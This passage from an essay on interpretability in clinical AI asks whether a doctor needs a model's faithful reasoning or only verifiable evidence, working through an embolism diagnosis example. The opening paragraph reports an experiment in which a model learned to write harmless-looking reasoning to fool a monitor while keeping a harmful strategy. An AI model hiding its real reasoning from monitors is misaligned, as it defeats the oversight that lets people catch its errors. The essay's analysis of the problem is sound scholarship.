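The point about training is stronger. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitoring program. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the harmful strategy. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may also write careful notes that leave out her doubts, but her colleagues know her and she could lose her licence. A flaw in a widely used model can also affect patients in every hospital that runs it, whereas one doctor's hidden prejudice affects only her own patients.

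The right to inspect a model matters only if inspection works, and nobody appears to have tried it on a clinical rationale. For now, the possibility of inspection is more a reason to do the research than a standard a hospital could apply. The double-standard objection is therefore a good reply to anyone who would reject a model merely because its rationale is incomplete, but it doesn't show that nobody should investigate what drives the model's answers.

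### Two meanings of "why"

A doctor who asks "Why pulmonary embolism?" may want to know what makes an embolism likely in this patient or what led the model to suggest it. An embolism may be likely because of the patient's leg, heart rate and recent surgery, while the model may have suggested it because of a referral letter. Rudin draws a similar distinction between explaining how the world works and explaining how a model works.

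The argument that interpretability is necessary for clinical use conflates two meanings of "reasons". Proponents use the word for evidence about the patient when they argue that clinicians need reasons to judge a diagnosis, but for whatever caused the model's output when they appeal to hidden errors and bias. Checking whether a diagnosis is right requires evidence that the clinician can verify, while finding out why the model gave it requires a faithful account or some other test of the model.

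The doctor can check the diagnosis for the breathless patient without the faithful account. Suppose again that the model copied "pulmonary embolism" from a referral letter and then wrote the four sentences. The doctor doesn't need to know about the letter to check them. She compares sentence 1 with the record and presses the calf herself. She knows from her training that sentence 2 is true. She adds up the Wells score for sentence 3, including her own judgement about the other diagnoses, and agrees with sentence 4 that a heart attack would not explain the leg. She then orders the scan, which shows a clot.

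Barez and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a model copies a diagnosis from cases in its training data but explains it with textbook knowledge. They accept that this explanation can help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, but warn that it can also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors.

The scan makes this case unusually favourable. A doctor deciding whether an elderly patient's poor memory comes from depression or early Alzheimer's disease may have no test that can settle the question that day. She can still check whether the cited symptoms are in the record and fit the diagnosis, but she will have to rely more on how the model weighs them. The model's past performance on similar patients and the factors that determine its answers therefore matter more to her.

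### Where checking the evidence is not enough

A doctor can verify every sentence of a rationale without discovering what it leaves out, such as a difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms. A faithful rationale would also omit this difference if the model overlooked it. But if the doctor knew that the rationale listed every finding that affected the model's answer, she could infer from the omission that the model had not used the difference, and she would know to consider it herself. With an unfaithful rationale, she cannot tell whether the model overlooked the difference or considered and dismissed it.

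Bias can also go undetected in this kind of check. A program might tend to rank a panic attack above embolism when the patient is a young woman, each time citing a fast heart rate, breathlessness and recent stress, all of which are in her record and fit a panic attack. A doctor who checked a single case might find the rationale reasonable. To see the pattern, someone would have to compare many patients, or change the sex or age in a record and run the program again. Ploug and Holm suggest altering the input in this way to investigate bias in an individual case. Doing so reveals something about why the model gave its answer, but the information comes from an experiment, not from the rationale.

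An unfaithful rationale can also lead a doctor to count one opinion twice. Rudin points out that people often have to combine a model's output with information it did not have, and that this is hard when they cannot see what it has already counted. New information is easy to add to the Wells score. If the patient mentions an earlier clot that is missing from her record, the doctor adds 1.5 points and the total rises from 9 to 10.5. With a language model, the doctor can type in the new fact and ask again. But if the model copied its answer from the referral letter, a doctor who has also read the letter may think that two independent sources support embolism when only one does.

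The same ignorance makes it hard to predict when the model will fail. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal, but whose real reason is that it would threaten the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but an employee who finds the money and tries again will be surprised to be rejected again.

The doctor could be misled in the same way. Suppose the program has been repeating the diagnoses in referral letters, and the letters have been right. After a dozen correct diagnoses with sensible rationales about swollen calves, she might conclude that the program is good at recognising leg clots. Then a patient arrives without a letter, or with one that mistakes an embolism for a chest infection. The program repeats the mistake and writes a plausible rationale for pneumonia. The doctor may still catch this error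 if she examines the patient's leg. A hospital deciding whether to use the program could have caught it earlier by removing the letters from some old records and running the program again.
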